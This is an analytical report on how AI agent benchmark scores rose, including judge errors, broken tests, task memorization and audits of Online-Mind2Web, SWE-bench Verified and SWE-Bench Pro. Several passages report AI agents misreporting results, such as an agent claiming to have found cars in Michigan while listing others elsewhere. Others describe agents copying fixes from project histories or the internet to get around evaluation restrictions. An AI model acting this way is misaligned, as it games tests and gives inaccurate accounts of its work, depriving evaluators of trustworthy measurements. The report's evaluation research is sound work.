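A language model had also written most of the tasks. Starting with some tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection written by crowdworkers, He and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more in the same style. They checked by hand that the new tasks did not repeat each other and that the answers were on the websites. Neither check filtered out easy tasks, and Xue and colleagues found that many needed very little navigation.

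To measure how easy the tasks were, they built a deliberately naive agent. It searched Google, opened one of the results and checked whether the answer was there. It did nothing else on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks spread across the 15 sites. The margin of error is about ten points either way, but even 41% would be high for an agent that cannot fill in a form. WebVoyager's design allowed this shortcut, since He and colleagues had given their agent an action for jumping to a search engine when it got stuck. If Operator solved every task the naive agent could, its 87% score would mean it solved about 73% of the rest.

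The last objection was to WebVoyager's judge, which sees the agent's final answer, including any false statements in it. In one run, Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. It said it had found some, but listed cars in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and Murrieta, California. Xue and colleagues found that answers like this often led the judge to pass failed runs. On the runs they collected, the judge agreed with people only 73.9% of the time when it used GPT-4o, compared with 85.3% in the original paper. Runs had also become longer. The original WebVoyager agent was limited to 15 steps, while Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots, too many for the judge to handle well.

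### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They first checked 650 of the old Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. The final set has 167 original Mind2Web tasks, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from a related benchmark and 75 new ones. Difficulty depends on how many steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks take up to five steps, the 143 medium ones six to ten, and the 74 hard ones at least eleven. The naive search agent solved 22% of a sample of 100 tasks, but only about 3% of the hard ones.

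Six agents then attempted all 300 tasks. Each run started on a specified website, and the agent had instructions not to use Google Search. At least two people graded every run from its screenshots and list of actions, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows the human graders' results beside those of WebJudge, a model judge that the same researchers designed.

| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
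|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

Xue and colleagues stressed that most recent agents had failed to beat SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The scores support this, but the bottom four agents were effectively tied. SeeAct finished two tasks ahead of Browser Use, and on 300 tasks a score near 30% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. SeeAct also ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The comparison therefore suggests that newer scaffolds had added little, but it does not show that agents as a whole had stopped improving.

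Operator's mistakes were often small, and more than half involved filters and sorting. For instance, when asked to find used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012, it set the filter to 2001 to 2012. It was also slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones.

### How WebJudge works

Human grading is slow and expensive, so Xue and colleagues wanted a model judge that false final answers could not mislead. WebJudge never sees the agent's final answer. It works in three steps:

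1. A model reads the task and lists its key points. For the Mercedes task, these would be the make, the range of years and sorting by highest price.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those with a rating of 3 or more, which prevents a long run from overwhelming it.
3. The model compares the key points with the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, and gives a verdict of success or failure. A filter set to 2001–2012 fails, because it has to match the requested range exactly.

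WebJudge agreed with people more often than earlier judges did, on 83.6% of runs with GPT-4o and 85.7% with o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The direction of its errors depended on the model. With GPT-4o it overrated all six agents, by an average of 7.8 points, and it gave Browser Use 40.1% where people gave 30.0%. With o4-mini it underrated all six, by an average of 3.8 points. That average is smaller than the share of wrong verdicts, about one in seven, because many of the errors canceled out.

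WebJudge's instructions for this benchmark include a mistake Operator actually made, the 2001–2012 filter, as an example of failure. WebJudge may therefore agree with people somewhat more often on these 300 tasks than on new ones. Xue and colleagues also tried it, with more general instructions, on *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of 1,302 agent runs from five other benchmarks. With o4-mini, 82% of the runs it passed were real successes, but it missed more than half of the successes. Those benchmarks' usual fixed grading rules missed 44% of them.

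### How much of the fall was inflation

Browser Use scored 89% on WebVoyager but 30% on Online-Mind2Web, and Operator scored 87% and 61%. Several things changed at once, so the whole difference should not be treated as inflation.

The new tasks were harder overall, but on the easy ones Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 90.4% and Operator 83.1%, close to what companies were reporting on WebVoyager. The WebVoyager scores were roughly accurate for simple tasks, but they misled people who took them to describe web tasks in general.

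The ban on Google Search makes sense in a test of whether agents can navigate websites, but someone who wants a lasagna recipe won't care whether the agent found it through Google. A fair estimate of an agent's usefulness would allow Google Search and include more tasks that agents can't complete with search alone.

To save money, Xue and colleagues also stopped Browser Use, SeeAct and Agent-E after 25 steps. In its own WebVoyager test, Browser Use had averaged 36 steps on Google Flights tasks and 33 on Booking.com tasks. Claude 3.7 could take 50 steps, and Operator ran in OpenAI's own browser and often took far more. Some of the gap between Operator and Browser Use may come from this difference in setup, though nobody has measured how much.

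The published numbers put a rough limit on how much the old judge's errors could explain. On Browser Use's Online-Mind2Web runs, the WebVoyager judge disagreed with people 28.7% of the time. If every disagreement was a failed run that the judge passed, it passed 41% of the failed runs. At that rate, a reported 89.1% corresponds to a true score of about 82%. The same calculation for Operator turns 87% into about 67%. Both results are worst cases and assume that the judge made errors as often on WebVoyager's simpler tasks. Lenient grading could have added a good deal to Operator's score, but it cannot explain most of Browser Use's fall to 30%. The harder tasks, the ban on Google and the step limit must account for much of the fall.

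Akkil and colleagues came closer to a direct test by running Operator on a repaired version of WebVoyager. They checked all 643 original tasks, replaced fixed dates with dates that update automatically, named the website the agent had to use, and wrote grading instructions for each task. Two people graded every run and agreed 95.9% of the time. Operator scored 68.6% overall, with 100% on Apple's website and 35% on Booking.com.

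This comparison is also imperfect. Akkil and colleagues removed easy tasks, such as finding the world record for the 100-meter sprint. They estimated that these made up about 15% of the original benchmark. About a tenth of their 535 tasks are deliberately demanding. Even if Operator had failed all of those, a score of 68.6% would mean it passed about 76% of the others, still 11 points below OpenAI's figure. Removing the easy tasks might explain two or three of those points. The rest could come from stricter grading, the rule that a task done on another website counts as a failure, or changes in the websites. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes a rival agent, so they had a commercial interest in a low score for Operator.

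There is also some evidence that other people can reproduce a company's score. TinyFish, another maker of web agents, commissioned a laboratory to run four agents on 641 WebVoyager tasks under the same conditions. Le's *#1 on WebVoyager* reports 88.3% for Browser Use, almost exactly what its maker had claimed for an earlier version. The graders were again language models, so the test does not show that the runs were successful.

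### The climb back to 97%

Developers quickly adopted the new benchmark. In November 2025, Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) reported that the start-up's agent had scored 78.7% with outside human graders, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use at 69.0%. By then WebJudge was making larger errors, because stronger agents had more successes for it to miss. It gave Yutori's agent 64.7% and Google's 57.3%, 14 and about 12 points too low.

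OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web using only screenshots, compared with 70.9% for the agent in the company's Atlas browser. VentureBeat repeated the 92.8% figure and attributed it to OpenAI. The score may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI doesn't specify who or what graded the runs, which scaffold the model used or which tasks it passed. WebJudge's record shows that the choice of judge alone can move a score by more than ten points.

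Browser Use then announced a score of 97%, which it called the highest ever. Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* describes how the company used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve its own web agent. Many Claude Code sessions ran in parallel, each repeating 20 cycles of changing the agent, testing it and studying the failures. The largest gain came from letting the agent write Python code to extract information from a page, where before it could only click and type. Most of the rest came from fixing hundreds of unusual cases.

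The company scored the result with its own judge. Müller argues that WebJudge no longer suits agents that write code, because it relies on screenshots and treats information that never appeared on screen as invented. The argument is partly convincing, but the company also used the new judge to guide the tuning, so some changes may have raised the score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The judge's early agreement with people does not rule this out.

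Müller addresses overfitting, which means tuning an agent so closely to particular tasks that it does worse on others. He says that Claude Code saw only a training portion of the tasks, that the agent also improved on older sets of tasks it had never seen, and that he spent most of his review time rejecting fixes that worked for a single task. These are the right precautions, but he doesn't say how many of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks were in the training portion, and the 97% score covers all 300. The benchmark's maintainers ask developers not to use its tasks as training data.

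In other respects Browser Use was more open than OpenAI. It removed no tasks this time, and published its prompts, results and verdicts so others can regrade the runs. Its comparison table is less careful, because it ranks scores from three different graders as if they were comparable: 97% from Browser Use's own judge, OpenAI's 93% from an unknown grader, and Operator's 61% from human graders.

The official leaderboard's rules are meant to prevent this. The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State team that maintains it, ranks human-graded and automatically graded results separately. Agents must start from the specified website, and developers must leave the agent's own statements out of what they give to WebJudge. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* states that a submission now needs both a WebJudge result and a human evaluation. Careerflow charges $3,500 for the human evaluation,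 assigns several reviewers to each task, and donates part of the fee to the Ohio State group. The developer pays regardless of the score, but a grading company still has some reason to keep its customers happy.

Human grading confirmed that scores this high were possible. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) reported 94.5% for the start-up's new agent, from an internal evaluation in May. The Ohio State group and Careerflow then graded the agent themselves and got 97.3%, so the company's own figure was too low. Another agent, Hark Handoff, has 97.67% on Careerflow's list. The two agents are one task apart, at 292 and 293 out of 300, and the benchmark can no longer show which is better. The best score had gone from 61% to saturation in about fourteen months.

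One company, Blink, reports a perfect score. Jain (2026), in *Online Mind2Web*, presented the benchmark in February as one that only his company, Blink, could beat. Careerflow, which graded Blink's runs, repeats the claim, although the leaderboard on the same page does not list Blink. Müller attributes Browser Use's few failures to websites that were down, ambiguous instructions and pages that had changed. If some tasks were impossible when Blink ran them, a perfect score would need explaining. But the maintainers have promised to replace broken tasks, and websites can come back online, so both accounts may be accurate.

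### What the rise measures

The best evidence of real progress is the series of human-graded scores, which rose from 61.3% in the spring of 2025 to 78.7% in November and 97.3% the following summer. Chance cannot explain a rise of 36 points on 300 tasks, and neither can lenient model judges, since people did the grading. The agents also improved at more than simple errands. On the hard tasks, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had scored 55.4%, and Yutori's two agents scored 71.1% and then 96.1%. Someone who concluded from the 2025 critique that web agents fail at most realistic tasks would have been badly out of date a year later.

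It is harder to tell how much of the rise would carry over to other tasks. The 300 tasks have been public since 2025, and a developer can fit an agent to them without training on them, by testing often and keeping the changes that raise the score. Yutori's own benchmark, Navi-Bench v2, offers some evidence. Yutori's newer agent scored 88.0% there, up from 72.0% for the older one, so the improvement was not confined to Online-Mind2Web. GPT-5.4 scored only 68.0%, almost 25 points below the figure OpenAI reported on Online-Mind2Web. Yutori designed the test and sells one of the agents in it, so its ranking of rivals deserves some suspicion. In OpenAI's launch post, a customer reports that GPT-5.4 succeeded on the first attempt at 95% of about 30,000 property-tax and homeowners' association websites, against 73% to 79% for earlier models. That would be strong evidence of progress on unfamiliar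 sites if it were independent, but OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

The scores also reflect improvements in both models and scaffolds. Operator worked from screenshots with a virtual mouse and keyboard, while Yutori's and Browser Use's newer agents can also read a page's underlying code and run programs on it. Users benefit from both kinds of improvement, but anyone forecasting what the next model will do should not attribute the whole gain to the model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs models in standard scaffolds, and the best result in its *Online Mind2Web* table is 42.3%, from GPT-5 in the old SeeAct scaffold. Nobody has published human-graded runs of one model in both an old scaffold and a new one, or of the top agents on tasks their developers had never seen.

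## Coding agents: two benchmarks adopted and withdrawn

Coding benchmarks can grade agents using tests that programmers have already written to check their own software, whereas web benchmarks need people or model judges to decide whether an agent succeeded. The best-known coding benchmark is SWE-bench, which takes its tasks and tests from real projects. OpenAI released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 and told developers to stop using it in February 2026. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice less than five months later. Faulty tests had lowered scores on both benchmarks, and remembered or copied answers had raised them.

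### From a GitHub issue to a graded task

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. People report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests to show that the change works.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They selected pull requests that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the test files. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

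The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. The grader runs the tests that the original fix turned from failing to passing, along with older tests (a median of 51) that catch damage to other features. The agent's code must pass all of them. This method assumes that tests written for one programmer's fix can fairly grade anyone else's.

The best model in the 2023 paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It was not working as an agent and had to write each fix from files that a search program chose by matching words in the issue. At one setting, the program missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8%.

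### Why OpenAI made the Verified set

By August 2024 the best agents were solving 20% of SWE-bench. OpenAI was using the benchmark to judge how well its models could work on their own, a risk it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) argued that many tasks were unfairly hard or impossible, which can make scores too low and hide that risk.

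One task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function accepted a "copy" setting but ignored it, and asked whether he was missing something. The project's developers decided to retire the setting. Their test checks that the function gives a warning with the exact wording they had settled on in a discussion the agent can't see, so an agent that made the setting work instead would fail.

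OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task for unclear instructions and for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI dropped the task if any of them saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably more than were unfair, since one objection was enough. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators chose 500 of the remaining tasks for the Verified set. OpenAI also published all the reviewers' ratings.

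GPT-4o's score in the best open-source scaffold rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified was somewhat easier. The reviewers estimated that 9% of its tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with about 22% of the original's. But scores also rose on tasks of similar difficulty, so the original had understated what agents could do.

Verified soon became the standard coding score in launch announcements. The score then spread to sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), an article accepted by the computing magazine Communications of the ACM.

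### The February 2026 audit

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material flaws in their tests or instructions.

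The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the agent must change a program that draws diagrams of Python code and comes with the code-checking tool pylint. The diagrams should show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmer wrote a helper function named get_annotation, and the tests load it by name, but the issue given to the agent doesn't mention it. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the tests crash before they check anything.

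In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests were too wide because they checked for things the instructions left out. One example comes from SymPy, an algebra library. A function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, where only remainders matter, missed the solution x = 0 to x⁵ = 17² when the remainders come from dividing by 17. Both sides then leave a remainder of zero. The original programmer fixed this bug and two other issues in one pull request. The task describes only this bug, but the tests cover all three issues, so models often fixed the bug correctly and still failed. Another 5.1% of the audited tasks had assorted flaws.

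The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that o3 found difficult, which were more likely than the rest to be broken. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If correct solutions could not pass any of them, the highest achievable score was 83.6%. The actual limit could be lower, because OpenAI gave its count as a minimum, or slightly higher, because OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and correct solutions might occasionally pass one. The best score, 80.9%, was less than three points below 83.6%, a gap smaller than the margin of error on a single run.

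The reviewers in 2024 had missed these 82 tasks. At that time the best agents failed most of the benchmark, so a failure was weak evidence that the task itself was broken. By 2026 the models were good enough that engineers could use their repeated failures to decide which tasks to check. But this method can miss tests that pass incomplete fixes. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, and some of those may have had such tests.

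### Fixes that models had seen before

OpenAI also complained that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django setting, edit_only, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1 and that the code it was editing might be older. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%.

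In OpenAI's example, the model had information about the answer that a fair test would have withheld. The programmers who handled the original issue couldn't have read the release notes, because they had not yet made the change the notes describe. Knowing a library's release notes is still useful to a programmer, and the example does not prove that the model had memorized this particular task.

OpenAI then tested directly whether models had memorized the tasks in Verified. For each task, it had GPT-5 question three models: OpenAI's own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task, the tests and the reference solution, and 15 turns to draw out details that the other model should not have been able to give. One model judge rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much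 away.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given part of a sentence from a Django issue, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact condition that the programmers had added. Gemini produced the correct new pattern for checking usernames from a task's ID alone. Claude quoted the lines that a fix had removed from Astropy, an astronomy library, including the comment above them. The Astropy example is weaker than the other two because those lines were in the code that every agent receives, and GPT-5's question had already included a description of what the fix did.

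The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it can't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence that a model had seen them, and a model that has memorized a fix may also be able to work it out. OpenAI reported evidence that models did better on tasks they had seen, but gave no figures, and concluded that gains on Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real ability. The flawed tests are good evidence that the benchmark had little room left to measure progress, but the published examples don't show that the recent gains came mostly from memorization.

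Others had raised the problem earlier. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models, but the models solved too few tasks for the comparison to reveal much. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen the tasks. Riddell, Ni and Cohan had found, as Ganhotra recounts, that models tested on two older coding benchmarks did much better on the problems most like their training data. *SWE-rebench* (2025) pointed out that teams also developed their scaffolds on SWE-bench tasks, which can raise scores even if the model has never seen the answers.

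### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, had released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*) designed the benchmark to address both weaknesses that OpenAI later reported in Verified.

To discourage contamination, Scale chose projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. It expected these terms to deter companies from training models on the code. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 such projects. Scale keeps another 858 tasks secret to check for overfitting, and a further 276 come from the private code of 18 start-ups. The tasks are also larger than Verified's. The average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files, whereas 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need changes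 to only one or two lines.

To stop tests from rejecting valid work, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements. Where necessary, they also named the functions that the tests called, which would have solved the problem with the pylint task. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues think the tests rejected many valid solutions when the model lacked these details. Detailed requirements also make a task easier, which may explain part of the difference. The scores depended heavily on how complete the lists were, and correct work could still fail if the writers missed a detail.

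OpenAI ran its memory test on Pro before recommending it. It found fewer and milder cases of memorization than on Verified, and no model recited a complete fix. OpenAI did not report a similar review of Pro's tests. Two weeks earlier, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* code page, Scale had removed some outdated tests, including ones that required the year to be 2025. Bing Liu, Scale's head of research, welcomed OpenAI's criticism of Verified and told Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, that the same limitations had been "core motivations" for Pro.

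OpenAI later reported that scores on Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the two figures come from very different setups. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium reasoning effort, with limits of 50 turns and $2 per task. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% in June 2026 in Anthropic's own scaffold, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5's SWE-Bench Pro Score Is Contested*. GPT-5 had already reached 41.8% in 2025 with high reasoning effort and without the $2 limit. Measured from that score, the rise is 38.5 points instead of 57.

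The table gives other examples of how much the setup matters. *SWE-Bench Pro* is Scale Labs' public leaderboard, and *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports tests by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit.

| Model | Who ran it | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | Deng and colleagues | SWE-agent, 50 turns and $2 | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, high effort | Deng and colleagues | SWE-agent, 50 turns and $2 | 25.9% |
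| GPT-5, high effort | Deng and colleagues | SWE-agent, no $2 limit | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | CAIS | Terminus 2 | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | CAIS | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | OpenAI's reported score | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Scale Labs | mini-swe-agent | 59.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Scale Labs | mini-swe-agent | 61.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic's own scaffold | 80.3% |

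Developers' scores were not always higher than outsiders'. CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, above Anthropic's own figure of 53.4%.

Agents improved a great deal in this period. On the start-ups' private code, which models are unlikely to have seen, the best score rose from 17.8% in the 2025 paper to 51.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Morph, a vendor of coding tools, took the later figure from Scale's leaderboard in September 2026. The 2025 runs probably had tighter limits, which may account for part of the rise.

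### The July 2026 audit

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, dated 8 July 2026, describes an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways.

In one review, agents based on Codex inspected each project's code, ran its tests and looked for patterns in the failed attempts. They could often tell whether nearby code made up for a vague instruction. After several such passes, a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other review, five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before using the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its "earlier recommendation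 to adopt SWE-Bench Pro."

Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so both counts leave out any flaws the filter missed. The engineers may also have been too strict, because they were more likely than the agent-assisted review to call a task broken. The two reviews agreed on the type of flaw in 74% of cases.

Many of the flaws had also appeared in Verified, including tests that accepted only one particular implementation and instructions that left out things the tests checked. Other instructions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task from Open Library, an online book catalog, in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Some tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass.

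### How scores rose above the ceiling

Claude Fable 5 had already scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, which is above the ceiling of about 70% suggested by an estimate that 30% of tasks are broken. The agent-assisted review left 531 tasks not judged broken, and the engineers left 482. Fable 5 must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks judged broken by the agent-assisted review, and at least 105 judged broken by the engineers.

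Weak tests raise scores by accepting incomplete fixes, which can explain some of those passes. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers chose weak tests as the problem more often than any other. The agent-assisted review put the figure at about 30 tasks, or 4.1%. But even if Fable 5 passed every task with weak tests, it must also have passed 26 tasks with other flaws by the agent-assisted count, or 36 by the engineers' count.

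An agent can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. A programmer who needs a function to get a type annotation might well call it get_annotation, and OpenAI acknowledged that some models might think of creating it. An agent can also remember the answer if the task was in its training data, and copyleft licenses had not kept the tasks out. As Ganhotra notes, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the Pro score with an asterisk and a warning about "evidence of memorization". Anthropic reported in its notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorization checks had flagged some of the problems in both Verified and Pro.

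CAIS found that agents with terminal access could look up the fix instead of remembering it, either by searching the project's saved history or by downloading the repaired code from the internet. For its own tests, CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but it warned that stronger models might find other ways around the restrictions. According to The Decoder, the testing company Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its coding index in mid-June, three weeks before OpenAI's retraction, because some models had copied solutions from project histories.

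Nobody has published a breakdown of how many passes came from weak tests, guessing, memory or copying, and the mix probably differs between models and scaffolds. The score alone cannot show whether Fable 5 copied anything.

A score on Verified also passed the limit that flawed tasks seemed to set. OpenAI had found 82 of the 500 tasks to be flawed, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. Tech Jack Solutions lists a score of 95.00% for Fable 5 from Vals AI, which is 11 points higher. That is 475 tasks, so the model passed at least 57 of the 82. Some of those tasks may have been more solvable than the engineers thought.

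### OpenAI as auditor

OpenAI sells coding agents, so it had a stake in which benchmarks people used. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the company released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the day after the date on its retraction. *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina, collected complaints that OpenAI had rejected Pro just after xAI's Grok 4.5 passed GPT-5.5 on it. The article was partly AI-edited and quoted social media, so it is better evidence that people made the accusation than of OpenAI's motives.

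When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex had scored only 31 on Pro, far below its results on the other tests in the index. Claude Code with Fable 5 still came first, with 77 points.

The timing does not make the audit wrong, and OpenAI is unlikely to have invented the problem to hide a bad score. The audit took 1,430 reviews, five for each of 286 tasks, so OpenAI probably started it well before publishing, although it could choose the date. OpenAI also admitted that its February advice had been poor, used its own model as an example of contamination, and described the flaws clearly enough for others to look for them. Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro for a different reason.

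Scale has commercial ties too. Fortune reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) that OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale after the company's deal with Meta. A Meta model now leads Scale's ranking. But OpenAI recommended Pro months after that break, so a dispute with Scale is unlikely to explain the retraction.

A more serious weakness is that OpenAI published only its overall results in 2026, not its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra points out, although it had released every rating in 2024. Without those verdicts, outsiders can't check the disputed cases or recalculate each model's score on the sound tasks to see whether the flaws had hurt OpenAI more than its rivals. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes this information. Fortune (2026) gave another reason for outside checks when it reported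 in September that OpenAI had republished its announcement of the Astra model with different scores, some of which seemed to favor Astra. A company spokesperson said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

As of October 2026, Scale had not mentioned the audit on its leaderboard page. It still stated there that top models scored around 23% on Pro, although the leader in the ranking below that text had 61.5%.

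### What developers report now

OpenAI named no replacement in July, but it called for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically for testing models, so that each task's instructions and tests match from the start. Yu Su of Ohio State University had told Sawers in February that every benchmark has a "shelf life" and that replacing one is a sign of progress. This describes saturation fairly well, but Pro's tests had always been faulty, and its high scores only led people to look more closely.

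SWE-bench's website still lists Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed", although Epoch can still run 484 of the tasks. Developers also still report Pro scores. In September 2026, Morph found a record score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in a collection of developers' own results, more than 28 points above the best result on Scale's leaderboard.

Some developers also report scores on private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for its previous model. Anthropic has published results from an internal coding test, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, promotes scores on its own CursorBench. Outsiders can't search private tasks for faulty tests the way OpenAI's engineers searched Pro's public tasks.

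Newer public tests leave more room for improvement. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Six leading models from different companies were within eight points of each other on the previous version but are more than 21 points apart on this one. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and finished last of the six, so the company did not design the test to favor its own model. Besides pass-or-fail tests, FrontierCode uses criteria based on whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

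## Coding agents: from passing tests to useful work

A coding agent can pass every test on a task and still write code that the project's maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into it, would reject. It can also write good code without saving anyone time, if checking the code takes as long as writing it would have. SWE-bench scores don't measure either problem, so some researchers have given agents tasks from their own work or asked maintainers to review agents' changes. Others have timed programmers with and without AI or tracked a company's output for years. The early results were much less favorable than the benchmark scores suggested. Later results are more favorable but harder to interpret.

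### Devin's launch in March 2024

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent with its own terminal, code editor and browser. Wu (2024) reported in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the issues it attempted on SWE-bench, compared with a previous best of 1.96%. One of the videos in the announcement showed Devin working on a job from the freelancing website Upwork.

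Cognition's benchmark testing was careful for its time. Its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days later, says that Devin attempted a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 of the 2,294 tasks, and solved 79, with up to 45 minutes for each run. Sampling error on 570 tasks is about 2.8 points either way, too small to explain the gap between Devin's 13.9% and the earlier score of 1.96%. Cognition deleted later versions of the code from each project's history so that Devin could not copy the fix, checked the successful runs by hand for copying from the internet, and published Devin's code changes. It also acknowledged that the models inside Devin had seen these projects in training, as rival models had.

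The comparison with Claude 2's score of 1.96% was less informative, because Claude 2 had not worked as an agent, whereas Devin could explore the whole project, run the code and correct its own mistakes. Cognition acknowledged that the two were not strictly comparable, and its chart used Claude 2's higher score of 4.80%, from runs in which it was given the right files. Much of the improvement may have come from letting a model work as an agent, but the scores don't show how much came from that and how much from any difference between the models.

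Cognition also noticed that a test can require details an agent has no way of knowing, a fault that OpenAI's audits would later document at length. When Devin could see the tests in advance, it solved 23% of a sample of 100 tasks. One of the tasks it newly solved required an error message with exact wording, so Cognition concluded that nobody could get a perfect score without seeing the tests.

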